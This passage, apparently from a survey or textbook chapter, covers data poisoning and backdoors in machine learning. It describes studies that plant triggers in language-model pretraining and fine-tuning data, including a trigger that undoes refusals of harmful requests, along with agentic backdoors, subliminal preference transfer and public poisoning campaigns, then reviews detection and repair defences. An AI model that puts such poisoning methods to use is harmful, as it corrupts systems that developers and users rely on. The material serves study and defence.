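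The implanted behaviour was the gibberish response that Zhang and colleagues had used. Each poison began like an ordinary document, followed by the trigger and then by random tokens. To measure success, Souly and colleagues compared what the models wrote with and without the trigger, using perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text of $T$ tokens is to a language model:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\Bigl(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\Bigr)$$

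Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, enough to noticeably degrade the text. For comparison, perplexity would be 100 if every token had a probability of 1%.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned samples but succeeded with 250 for every model size, and by the end of training the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. The backdoor appeared at a similar point in each run, after the model had seen a similar number of poisoned samples.

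The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them totaled 420,000. The table shows how small a share of the training data this is at the standard dataset sizes. If an attack's success depended on that share, an attacker would need enough poisoned documents to match the share in the smallest model's training data, and the last column gives that number.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of 250 poisons | Poisons needed to keep the share at 0.0035% |
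|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 250 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% | about 830 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | about 2,900 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | about 5,400 |

Extra clean data probably had little effect because hardly any of it contains the trigger, just as ordinary road signs have no sticker. Souly and colleagues also point out that larger models learn more from each example, which may offset any dilution that does occur.

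Souly and colleagues then tested another behaviour, in which the trigger made the model switch from English to German. They used Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters whose makers had published checkpoints from its training. The team resumed training from halfway through the original run, with poisoned examples making up between 0.1% and 5% of the data. Models trained on the same number of poisoned examples switched languages about equally often, whatever the percentage.

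How the poisons were spread across batches mattered a little. When many fell into the same batch, the attack needed more in total, possibly because the model has to take a certain number of training steps on poisoned data. In one test, where the poisoned batches contained nothing but poisons, the attack took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, to work well. The number was about the same whether the model was a quarter of the way through training or almost at the end. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour and one way of mixing the data, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more poisons.

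### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Companies often fine-tune a finished model, which means adapting it with a smaller dataset of their own. They may buy that data from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and poisoned examples. Each poisoned example was a harmful request that contained the trigger, followed by an answer that complied.

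Souly and colleagues varied the amount of harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. How often the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests again depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and adding harmless data had little effect. The models still refused harmful requests without the trigger, and mostly refused those with a similar phrase. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, showed the same pattern.

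Adding clean data may help an attacker in some cases. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes how diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect. Its experiments used small open models and mostly harmless traits, such as a preference for owls or a nineteenth-century manner, but they also covered misaligned answers in a chat model and a backdoor in a handwritten-digit classifier. The effect can arise without an attacker, so a developer who adds clean data as a precaution could accidentally strengthen an unwanted trait.

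### Does the backdoor reach the finished product?

Souly and colleagues did not demonstrate a complete attack on a chatbot. They put the poisoned documents straight into the training data, so these did not have to get past a crawler or a quality filter. In a small follow-up test, the backdoors from pretraining no longer worked after post-training. Further training on clean text also slowly weakened the backdoor that made models switch to German, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned documents had been mixed in.

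This result may not contradict that of Zhang and colleagues, whose gibberish backdoor did survive, because the experiments differ. At their lowest effective rate, 0.001% of 100 billion tokens, Zhang and colleagues used a million tokens of poison, more than twice as many as 250 of Souly and colleagues' documents contain. They also wrote their poisons as chats, to suit the model's later use. Implanting a backdoor may simply take fewer poisons than making it last.

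Work from 2026 has taken up both gaps. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examines how an outsider's text gets into training data. It follows text that outsiders add to other people's web pages from the page to the crawl, and then through the filtering that turns a crawl into a training set. This route covers far more of the data than Wikipedia does.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) examines whether poisoned pretraining data can make an agent, a model that acts on a computer, carry out a harmful action after all its later training. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), describes an experiment of this kind by researchers at Berkeley, the University of Illinois and Anthropic. They pretrained models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters with 0.1% of the text poisoned. The poisons resembled ordinary software documents, such as notes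 describing a change to a program. The researchers then used only clean data to train the models as agents that issue commands on a computer, through sample answers, preference comparisons and reinforcement learning.

The backdoor survived all three. When a file's location contained a certain company name, the largest model produced the attacker's command for 92.7% of the test prompts, and it never did so on ordinary requests. The researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the command appeared at least once. If every prompt had the same chance of producing the command, 92.7% would correspond to about 8% per run. That rate is still serious for an agent that handles thousands of tasks, because a single harmful command can do harm. Larger models were again more vulnerable.

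This is the strongest evidence so far that poisoned web text could affect how a finished system behaves. But the poisoned share was fixed at 0.1%, so the result does not show that a few hundred documents would be enough. The models were also far smaller than commercial ones.

### Attempts outside the laboratory

Few attempts to poison real systems are on record. Wallace and colleagues mention that spammers have tried to poison Gmail's filter. In 2023 Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that someone had already exploited expired domains. They searched two datasets for domains that had changed hands and now served different pictures. They found none in LAION-400M and one in Conceptual Captions, a domain whose new owner was showing advertisements.

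Some people now try to poison models openly. In January 2026 a group launched Poison Fountain, which asks website owners to hide links in their pages so that AI companies' crawlers will collect corrupted data. The data is computer code with logical errors and other bugs. The group's stated aim is "to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems" (Landymore, 2026, *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems*). An anonymous member told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind it work for major American AI companies. Landymore notes that it is unclear how many sites will take part, or how easily the companies can filter the material out.

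The result about 250 documents says little about Poison Fountain's chances, because the project wants to make models worse in general and does not use a trigger. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied that kind of damage. They trained language models with various shares $\varepsilon$ of corrupted text and measured $\Delta$, the relative rise in perplexity on clean text. It roughly followed a power law:

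$$\Delta\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

Here the share of the data does matter. If the model's parameters responded smoothly to the poison, $a$ would be 2, and cutting the share to a tenth would cut the damage to a hundredth. Halder and colleagues measured exponents that were not whole numbers and that changed with model size and length of training. They suggest that a model learns much from rare examples, and that a model that stays sensitive to them is also more sensitive to poison. In any case, a campaign like Poison Fountain would have to supply text in bulk, which is probably easier to notice and filter than a few hundred scattered documents.

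A second campaign operates on Reddit, where the group r/poison had 46,000 followers by August 2026. Its members post false stories as personal accounts, hoping that AI companies will collect them. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), such groups once got the AI search summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. This affected a product in use, but it is weak evidence of poisoning, because a search summary normally draws on pages the search engine has just found and can repeat a false story without any change to the model's parameters.

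Neither campaign has been shown to have affected a deployed model through its training data. The lack of known backdoor cases is only mildly reassuring, though, because a backdoored model behaves normally until someone uses the trigger. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own pretraining data at several rates and check which ones remain in the finished model.

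## Can poisoned examples be found in a dataset?

Sanitization means finding and removing suspicious examples before or during training. Most methods assume that a poison must differ from clean examples somehow, or it could not change what the model learns. It is hard to know which difference to look for. An odd example may be a genuine photograph of an unusual bird, and an attacker who expects a filter can try to make poisons that pass it.

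### Distance from the class centre

The simplest filter computes the average of each class and removes the examples farthest from it. Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied two versions for classifiers with two classes. The sphere filter keeps an example $x$ with label $y$ if it lies within a radius $r_y$ of its class average $\mu_y$. The slab filter measures distance only along the line that joins the two averages:

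$$\|x-\mu_y\|\le r_y\qquad\text{and}\qquad |\langle x-\mu_y,\;\mu_y-\mu_{-y}\rangle|\le s_y$$

Here $\mu_{-y}$ is the average of the other class and $s_y$ is the slab's limit. The sphere limits distance equally in every direction, while the slab limits it only along the direction that separates the classes.

A filter that stops ten known attacks may still fail against the eleventh. Steinhardt and colleagues therefore calculated how much damage any untargeted attack could do if it had to pass the filter. Suppose the attacker adds $\varepsilon n$ poisons to $n$ clean examples, and let $F$ be the set of all examples that the filter would let through. For any choice of parameters $\theta$, the test loss of the victim's model is then at most about

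$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}L(\theta;x_i,y_i)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}L(\theta;x,y)$$

The first term is the loss on clean data. The second is the loss on the poisoned examples if all of them sit at the single most harmful point the filter allows. An algorithm searches for the $\theta$ that makes this limit as low as possible, and the harmful points it finds along the way form a real attack. If that attack does nearly as much damage as the limit allows, the limit is close to the worst damage an attacker can do.

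The limit is approximate because it assumes that loss on clean training data is close to loss on test data, and that the filter keeps important clean examples. The method also needs a simple kind of loss function, so it covers support vector machines but not neural networks.

In the first experiments, the filter used the true class averages, which a real defender would not know. On two image tasks, telling 1 from 7 and dogs from fish, no attack that Steinhardt and colleagues tried raised the test error above 4%, even with 30% as many poisoned examples as clean ones. The calculated limits were 7% and 10%. Film reviews from the IMDB website were much easier to attack, and 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23%. The reviews contain 89,527 distinct words, many of them irrelevant to whether a review is positive, so an attacker can vary the poisoned examples widely while keeping them inside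 the sphere and the slab.

A real defender has to compute the averages from data that may contain poisoned examples. When the filter used such averages, 30% poison raised the error on the digits to 40%, because the poisoned examples shifted the averages and rotated the slab. With 5% poison or less, the digits were still safe.

A year later, the same three researchers tested new attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (Koh, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018). They added three more filters, which removed examples that the model fitted badly, that were far from their nearest neighbours, or that did not follow the main patterns of variation in the data. Each filter discarded 5% of every class. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, but their own attacks did. With 3% poison, the error of a spam classifier trained on Enron emails rose from 3%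 to 24%, and the error on the IMDB reviews rose from 12% to 29%.

Anomaly detectors are good at catching independent errors, such as random noise, but an attacker can coordinate the poisons so that each one looks normal. Koh and colleagues gave their attacker extensive knowledge, including the clean training data, the test set and the defender's training procedure, and they tested only linear classifiers. Even so, the result undermined the common practice of evaluating filters against attacks designed without filters in mind.

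### Spectral signatures

These filters mostly worked on the inputs themselves, such as word counts. Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, looked for backdoor poisons in a network's features instead. A trigger is a very good predictor of the attacker's label, so training should strengthen its signal inside the network. When they applied their method directly to pixels, the signal was too weak to detect. Their procedure has five steps:

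1. Train a network on the untrusted dataset.
2. Take all the examples with one label, compute their features in a late layer, and subtract the average.
3. Find the direction in which the resulting numbers vary most.
4. Give each example a score, the square of its position along that direction.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, repeat for every other label, and retrain from scratch.

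With $R(x_i)$ for the features of an example, $\hat R$ for their average and $v$ for the direction of greatest variance (a vector of length 1), the score is

$$\tau_i=\langle R(x_i)-\hat R,\;v\rangle^2$$

Suppose eight pictures are labeled "bird" and the network has only two features. Two of the pictures are poisons, and one of the real birds looks unusual. The average feature vector of all eight is (1, 0).

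| Pictures | Features | After subtracting the average | Squared distance from the average | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two poisons | (4, 0) | (3, 0) | 9 | 9 |
| One unusual bird | (0, 3) | (−1, 3) | 10 | 1 |
| Three ordinary birds | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 2 | 1 |
| Two ordinary birds | (0, 0) | (−1, 0) | 1 | 1 |

The variance is 3 along the first feature and 1.5 along the second, and the features are uncorrelated, so $v$ points along the first feature. A filter based on distance would remove the unusual bird before either poison. The spectral score is 9 for each poison and 1 for every real bird, because the two poisons are shifted in the same direction, while the unusual bird is the only example shifted in its direction.

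The defender has to guess an upper limit on the number of poisons, and the procedure removes 1.5 times that many examples from every class. With a limit of two, it would remove both poisons and one real bird here, along with three pictures from each class the attacker never touched.

Tran and colleagues proved that the method works if the poisons' average is far enough from the clean average. Let $\varepsilon$ be the poisons' share of the class and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance of either group in any direction. Then it is enough that

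$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}}-\mu_{\text{poison}}\|^2\ge\frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

To meet this condition, the two averages must be about 7.7σ apart if 10% of the class is poison, and about 24.5σ apart if 1% is, because a few poisons add little to the total variance. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and the bird example works without meeting it, but it suggests that small attacks may be harder to detect. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) reports that, in tests on models of computer code, attacks succeeded every time with a poisoning rate of only 1%.

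On CIFAR-10, Tran and colleagues added 250 poisoned pictures to the 5,000 pictures of one class, using a single pixel or a small shape as the trigger. Before filtering, the backdoors worked on 74% to 99.8% of test pictures. One round of filtering left at most one poisoned picture in most runs and 57 in the worst. After retraining, networks rarely gave the attacker's label to pictures with the trigger, at most 1.5 percentage points more often than a clean network did. The method also worked when cats and dogs shared the label "pets", which made the clean pictures in the class more varied.

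All these poisons were mislabelled pictures with a visible trigger. Saha and colleagues tried the method on their hidden-trigger poisons, which have correct labels and no visible patch. They made the task easier by running the filter only on the poisoned class. It flagged 135 pictures in a class with 100 poisons, but for most pairs of classes none of the 135 was a poison. Picking 135 pictures at random would have caught about 15. The poisons' features lay among those of the clean pictures, so the direction of greatest variance must have reflected some natural difference between the clean pictures.

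### Two clusters in one class

*Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar observation. A backdoored network may label one picture as a speed-limit sign because it shows a speed limit, and another because it shows a stop sign with a sticker. This difference should be visible in the network's last hidden layer.

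Activation clustering takes the features of all examples with one label, compresses each example's features to ten numbers, and splits the examples into two groups with k-means. K-means repeatedly assigns each point to the nearer of two centres, then moves each centre to the mean of its points. It produces two groups even from clean data, so the defender still has to decide whether one of them is poison.

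The most reliable check was to train a new network without the suspicious group and see how it classified that group. Clean pictures mostly got the label they already had, while 90–98% of poisoned digits were classified as the digit they originally came from. Comparing the sizes of the groups needs less computation. Clean classes split fairly evenly, at worst 70 to 30, while a class with 15% poison usually split 85 to 15.

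With 10% poison in each class of handwritten digits, the clustering put 99.97% of examples in the right group, against 58.6% when it used raw pixels. It made no mistakes on traffic signs or film reviews. For the reviews, Chen and colleagues also listed the main words in each group so that a person could check the result, which would help a curator more than a score alone. The trigger, a made-up signature at the end of each poisoned review, was at the top of the smaller group's list, alongside "good" and "fun", which are strange words for reviews labelled negative.

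Chen and colleagues suggest that the method works because poisons resemble the class they came from, which the network must still tell apart from the attacker's class to stay accurate. This reasoning does not cover clean-label attacks, whose poisons do not come from another class. It can also fail with mislabelled poisons. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) notes that the groups separate poorly when the trigger is subtle, such as one pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture.

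### Asking the neighbours

Targeted clean-label poisons have no trigger to look for, but their position in feature space can reveal the early ones. Feature collision and Convex Polytope both place poisons near the target, so a frog image poisoned to make the model misclassify an aeroplane will have aeroplanes as neighbours.

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019) turned this into a filter in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*. For each training picture, the filter finds the $k$ pictures with the most similar features and takes their most common label. If the picture's own label is different, the filter removes the picture. When $k$ is more than twice the number of poisons, the poisons cannot be a majority of any picture's neighbours, so the surrounding aeroplanes should outvote them.

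| Filter | Feature-collision poisons removed | Clean pictures lost | Convex Polytope poisons removed | Clean pictures lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Distance from class average | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10% | 47 of 510 | 10% |

Every attack failed after the nearest-neighbour filter was applied. The defender does not know how many poisons there are, but the filter worked well over a wide range of $k$, and Peri and colleagues recommend one to two times the number of pictures in a class. If $k$ is much larger, the neighbours include pictures from other classes and the filter removes too many clean pictures. If the target's class is smaller than the others, the poisons have fewer clean neighbours, and copying that class's pictures until the classes were equal in size solved this problem.

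Peri and colleagues' filter uses features from a network trained on clean data, which suits transfer learning but not training from scratch on a poisoned dataset. They also acknowledge that the filter may be less effective if poisons do not gather near the target's class. Aghakhani and colleagues found such cases with the Bullseye Polytope attack. Most poisons got through the filter when they outnumbered the clean pictures of the target's true class, and the filter was less effective when the target belonged to none of the model's classes. In one test, stopping the attack completely required discarding more than 70 pictures, 45 of them clean. Outlier filters also largely failed against Witches' Brew.

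### When is a hat a backdoor?

Statistical methods for finding corrupted data usually start from a description of what clean data looks like, such as a bell curve. Nobody has such a description for photographs. Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without one, a backdoor trigger is just another feature of the data.

In one experiment, researchers pasted computer-generated hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet without changing the labels. A model trained on the result tended to classify images as cats when a hat was added to them. This is a backdoor by the usual definition, but every poisoned picture is a correctly labelled cat in a hat, and an unpoisoned dataset could contain the same pictures. An attacker may not need to change the data at all. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ordinary ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball",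 and adding antlers makes a CIFAR-10 model more likely to classify an image as "deer".

Activation clustering does not help detect such natural triggers. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the score meant to reveal two separate groups was often as high for sets of clean pictures as for sets that included pictures with a trigger, and sometimes higher.

Every method for finding backdoor poisons must therefore rely on some assumption about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort the existing defences by these assumptions.

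| Assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisons and clean examples form separate groups in feature space | The attacker designs poisons that mix with the clean examples |
| The trigger is small or has a certain form | The trigger is something like a hat |
| Poisons do not help the model classify clean examples | The attack is clean-label, so the poisons may help |
| The features a model needs appear in more examples than the attacker controls | Many useful features are rare |

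Spectral signatures and activation clustering both depend on poisoned and clean examples forming separate groups. Chen and colleagues saw no obvious way around activation clustering in 2018, but researchers have since built adaptive attacks that leave no such groups.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose to assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g_\phi(k)$ be how well models do, on average, on examples with a feature $\phi$ when $k$ of their training examples have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more such example:

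$$s_\phi(k)=g_\phi(k+1)-g_\phi(k)$$

A feature is strong if adding a few training examples that contain it greatly changes how the model responds to it. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a model a lot with that breed, while one more picture with grass in it changes very little. A backdoor trigger has to be a strong feature, because a few hundred poisoned examples take the model from ignoring it to responding to it. If a natural feature were stronger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to flag the attacker's feature instead.

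To measure strength without knowing the feature, they trained 100,000 small networks, each on a random half of CIFAR-10. From the results they estimated a weight $w_{z,i}$ for every pair of pictures, which describes how much having picture $i$ in the training set $S'$ improves the model's output $f$ on picture $z$:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(z;S')]\approx\sum_{i\in S'}w_{z,i}$$

Poisoned pictures strongly support one another because each teaches the model the trigger that the others contain. An algorithm searches for groups of pictures with unusually high mutual weights, and the defender removes the 10% of the dataset that appears most often in these groups. The next table shows how accurately models classified test pictures that contained the trigger. A model without a backdoor scores about 86%.

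| Attack (share of the dataset poisoned) | No defence | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures | Inverse self-paced learning | Strongest feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels (1.5%) | 20% | 20% | 31% | 86% | 85% |
| False labels (5%) | 11% | 11% | 13% | 85% | 84% |
| Clean-label, pictures made harder to recognise (5%) | 42% | 51% | 86% | 86% | 85% |
| Clean-label, trigger only (10%) | 52% | 57% | 72% | 71% | 85% |

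Activation clustering, which had separated digits nearly perfectly, did almost nothing against false labels here. Inverse self-paced learning, an earlier method, assumes that poisons do not help the model with clean examples. It did well against every attack except the last, in which the poisons were ordinary, correctly labeled pictures with a patch added.

The new method was the only one of the four that worked against every attack tested, though it lowered accuracy on clean pictures by 1.6 to 3.3 points. But Khaddaj and colleagues also found a case where their assumption failed. In another test with 5% poison, half of the poisons were enough to teach the trigger fully, so adding more had no effect and the measured strength was close to zero. Training on random 30% subsets instead of halves fixed this. They could diagnose the problem because they knew which pictures were poisoned, which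 a real defender would not know. Training 100,000 models is also infeasible when each is the size of a language model.

### Text with nothing to find

A defender can have a language model read text data and flag anything suspicious, but this helps only if the text contains something suspicious. In subliminal learning, an effect that Cloud and colleagues described in 2025, it apparently does not. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) explains the set-up. A "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues sequences of random numbers. A filter deletes every answer that contains anything except three-digit numbers and separators. A "student" model fine-tuned on the remaining numbers, without the instruction, becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

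One proposed explanation is that tokens are entangled inside a model, so raising the probability of "cat" slightly changes the probabilities of certain numbers too. A student built on the same base model has the same entanglements, so learning those numbers makes "cat" more likely. This fits the main condition of the effect, that teacher and student share a base model. The effect nearly vanished when the open model Qwen learned from data written by OpenAI's GPT-4o.

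In the open models they studied, Nief and colleagues found that the effect also depended on LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by freezing the original parameters and training a small set of additional ones. The rank, which sets how many parameters are added, had to be neither too low nor too high, and the best value differed between animals. When they fine-tuned all the parameters, the effect disappeared.

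The effect also depended on the system prompt, the instruction given before a conversation. At one rank, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with an empty one. The rate before fine-tuning was 8.9%. Nief and colleagues call the effect a fragile artifact and an unstable way to pass on behaviour. However, Cloud and colleagues had also found it in models fine-tuned through OpenAI's commercial service, whose training method OpenAI does not publish.

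Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, removed the need for a shared base model by using ordinary text instead of numbers. They had a teacher model answer 52,000 everyday requests from Alpaca, a public set of instructions, and told it to be concise and to favour a chosen subject, such as the United Kingdom or Ronald Reagan. They then deleted every answer that matched any of about 100 word patterns related to the subject, or in which a second model detected any warmth towards it. The remaining answers looked like a dataset for teaching a model to answer briefly.

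Students from other model families still picked up the preference, to varying degrees. After training on the Reagan data, Llama 3.1 named Reagan in 74% of answers to questions about its favourites, Qwen3 in 96%, and Gemma 4 in only 6%. Students trained on answers from an unbiased teacher never named him.

Draganov and colleagues tested 11 defences on the data, including word counts, spectral signatures and activation clustering, and none reliably stopped the attack. A classifier trained on labelled poisons could distinguish clean data and the four poisoned subjects with only about 30% accuracy, when guessing would give 20%. They also gave a grading model, GPT-5.1-mini, a full description of the attack and the subject. Among the answers it removed from the British dataset was a list of things people forget for a party that included "bin liners". But removing such answers did not eliminate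 the preference, and neither did having another model rewrite every answer in the dataset, which changed "bin liners" to "trash bags". The word counts and the grader did stop more conventional poisoning attacks, so these failures were probably not due to badly built filters.

In the main experiments, however, every example came from the biased teacher. A filter that looks for a suspicious minority is of little use when there is no clean majority. The attack weakened as the share of clean data grew, and 2,000 poisons among 5,000 examples worked as well as 4,000 among 10,000. Souly and colleagues had found the opposite for simple backdoors. An outsider with a few hundred documents probably could not use this attack, but a company that sells fine-tuning data could.

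Draganov and colleagues conclude that developers need to record where their data came from and audit the finished model, as well as filter the data. Their audits of the trained student models sometimes revealed the attack, but less often when the preference depended on a trigger. Contamination may be easier to detect in a model's internal features than in its answers. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compared these features before and after fine-tuning and detected contamination when it made up 1% of the data, whereas harmful text did not appear in the model's answers until the contaminated share passed 7.5%.

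## Can a backdoored model be recognised and repaired?

A company that has only the finished model cannot filter the training data. Testing the model on correctly labelled examples won't reveal a backdoor, because none of them contains the trigger. Defences therefore look for traces of a backdoor in the model itself, or check the inputs it receives once it is in use.

### Searching for a shortcut

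*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) treats a trigger as a shortcut to a label. Only a large change to pictures of all other signs would make a clean traffic-sign classifier label them "speed limit", but a small sticker is enough if the model has a backdoor for that label. For each label, the method therefore looks for the smallest pattern that makes the model give every input that label.

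A pattern consists of colours $\Delta$ and a mask $m$, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). Stamping it on a picture $x$ gives

$$x'=(1-m)\,x+m\,\Delta$$

For a label $y_t$, the defender takes a set $X$ of clean pictures and solves

$$\min_{m,\Delta}\;\sum_{x\in X}L\bigl(f(x'),\,y_t\bigr)+\lambda\,\|m\|_1$$

The first term is small when the model gives the stamped pictures the label $y_t$. The second is the sum of the mask's values, and minimising it keeps the pattern small. The search adjusts $\lambda$ as it runs so that the pattern still works on more than 99% of the pictures.

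After repeating this for every label, the defender checks whether any pattern is abnormally small. With $s_t$ for the size of the pattern for label $t$, the anomaly index is

$$a_t=\frac{|s_t-\text{median}(s)|}{1.4826\cdot\text{median}_j\,|s_j-\text{median}(s)|}$$

The denominator measures the typical spread of the sizes, and a single extreme value hardly affects it. Suppose the patterns for nine labels have sizes 12, 55, 58, 60, 62, 64, 66, 70 and 73. The median is 62 and the median distance from it is 4, so the label whose pattern has size 12 has an index of 50/5.93, or 8.4. The method flags a label if its index is above 2 and its pattern is smaller than the median.

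Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models, four of which they had poisoned themselves with a white square covering about 1% of the picture. All six had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. The method always flagged the attacker's label, but in a face-recognition model with 1,283 labels it also flagged 23 that the attacker had not targeted. Searching all of that model's labels took 5.2 hours on one GPU. Stopping unpromising searches early cut this to 1.3 hours.

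### Repair with the recovered pattern

The recovered pattern also helps with repair. The method that worked best, which Wang and colleagues call unlearning, is to stamp the pattern on some clean pictures, keep their correct labels, and briefly train the model on them. One pass over a sample a tenth the size of the training set was usually enough. The attacks then succeeded at most 6.7% of the time, and accuracy on clean pictures fell by at most 3.6 percentage points. But the sample came from the original training data, so a buyer would have to find a substitute.

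Another method, pruning, switches off the units that respond most strongly to the recovered pattern. It was less reliable when that pattern differed from the real trigger. In one face-recognition model, pruning 30% of the units in one layer reduced the success rate of the recovered pattern to 10.1%, but the attacker's own trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. A defender who tested the repair with the recovered pattern would have wrongly concluded that it had worked. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020), a review, also warns that removal becomes much less effective when the two patterns do not match.

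Detection also has limits, mostly because it searches for one small pattern. On traffic signs, it failed once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels, about a fifth of the picture, because the pattern for the attacker's label was then no smaller than those for other labels. It also became unreliable when more than 8 of the 43 labels had backdoors, since small patterns were no longer unusual. If a trigger works only on certain classes, the defender has to search every pair of source and target labels, which for 43 labels means 1,806 searches instead of 43. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, point out that such methods also miss triggers that are not patterns at a fixed place in the picture, such as a change in the style of the whole image.

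### Training a classifier to judge models

A defender can avoid guessing what a trigger looks like by learning from examples of backdoored models. For *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) trained many small "shadow" models for the same task as the suspect model, some clean and some with backdoors whose settings were chosen at random. A meta-classifier then learned to tell the two groups apart from their outputs on a few test inputs. Training adjusted these inputs along with the meta-classifier to make the groups easier to distinguish. Kolouri and colleagues developed a similar method around the same time.

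Xu and colleagues' meta-classifier needed only ten test inputs to detect a backdoored model, and the defender did not need to see the model's parameters. Its average AUC was 0.97 across tasks involving images, speech, text and tables. AUC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would score 0.5. Xu and colleagues also considered an attacker who knows the meta-classifier and trains a model to fool it. To counter this, they set part of the detector at random when it ran and retrained the rest to fit, which kept the AUC at around 0.9.

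The main burden is training the shadow models, because every new task needs its own set. They can perform much worse than the suspect model, and Xu and colleagues trained them with only 2% as much data. The approach is practical for small image classifiers, but hardly for language models with billions of parameters.

### Checking inputs and removing idle units

STRIP, a defence from 2019, leaves the model alone and checks each input as it arrives. It blends the input with several clean pictures and looks at the model's answers. Blending an ordinary picture with others should produce a variety of labels, whereas a picture with a trigger should keep getting the attacker's label. STRIP measures the variety by the entropy of the answers:

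$$H=-\sum_{k}p_k\log_2 p_k$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that the model gives to label $k$. The entropy is 3.3 if ten labels are equally likely and 0 if the model is certain of one. STRIP rejects inputs whose average entropy is suspiciously low.

Fine-pruning, a 2018 defence, assumes that a backdoor uses units that are idle on clean inputs. The defender runs clean images through the network, removes the least active units, and retrains the rest on clean data. When Wang and colleagues tried it on their traffic-sign model, accuracy fell rapidly.

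### A comparison at the 2020 workshop

Siddharth Garg had helped develop both fine-pruning and the original sticker backdoor on stop signs. Veldanda and Garg (2020) tested fine-pruning and several other defences against backdoors that broke the defences' assumptions, in *On Evaluating Neural Network Backdoor Defenses* at the NeurIPS workshop. The table covers seven of the nine backdoors. For STRIP, it gives the share of triggered inputs that got through when the defence was set to reject 3% of clean inputs.

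| Backdoor | Success, no defence | After fine-pruning | After Neural Cleanse | Missed by STRIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every digit read as the next one up | 96% | 57% | Defence failed | 99% |
| Noise pattern, clean-label | 100% | 15% | 5%* | 43% |
| Yellow triangle and red square together | 100% | 100% | 100%* | 22% |
| Post-it note on a traffic sign | 100% | 100% | 12% | 100% |
| Photo filter over the whole traffic sign | 90% | 46% | 29% | 100% |
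| Sunglasses on a face | 100% | 96% | 38%* | 10% |
| Lipstick on a face | 92% | 91% | 28%* | 18% |

\* Veldanda and Garg told the defence which label the attacker had chosen.

No defence worked against all the backdoors, even by the lenient standard of an attack rate below 20%. Neural Cleanse did well on the Post-it note, the kind of trigger it was designed for. STRIP relies on a trigger always leading to the same label, so it missed nearly every digit in the first row, where the wrong answer depends on the digit. It also missed every Post-it note, even though that trigger did lead to a single label.

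Fine-pruning originally removed a sunglasses backdoor. When Veldanda and Garg trained the same backdoor with different settings, such as another step size, clean faces also activated the units that the backdoor used, and pruning no longer worked. An attacker could easily make such a change, even by accident. Veldanda and Garg searched for the settings that made each attack most effective, so the table shows strong attacks rather than typical ones.

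### TrojAI

The largest test of such defences was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. It began in 2020 and concentrated on finished models whose training data the buyer cannot see. Its final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes the design and results ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor).

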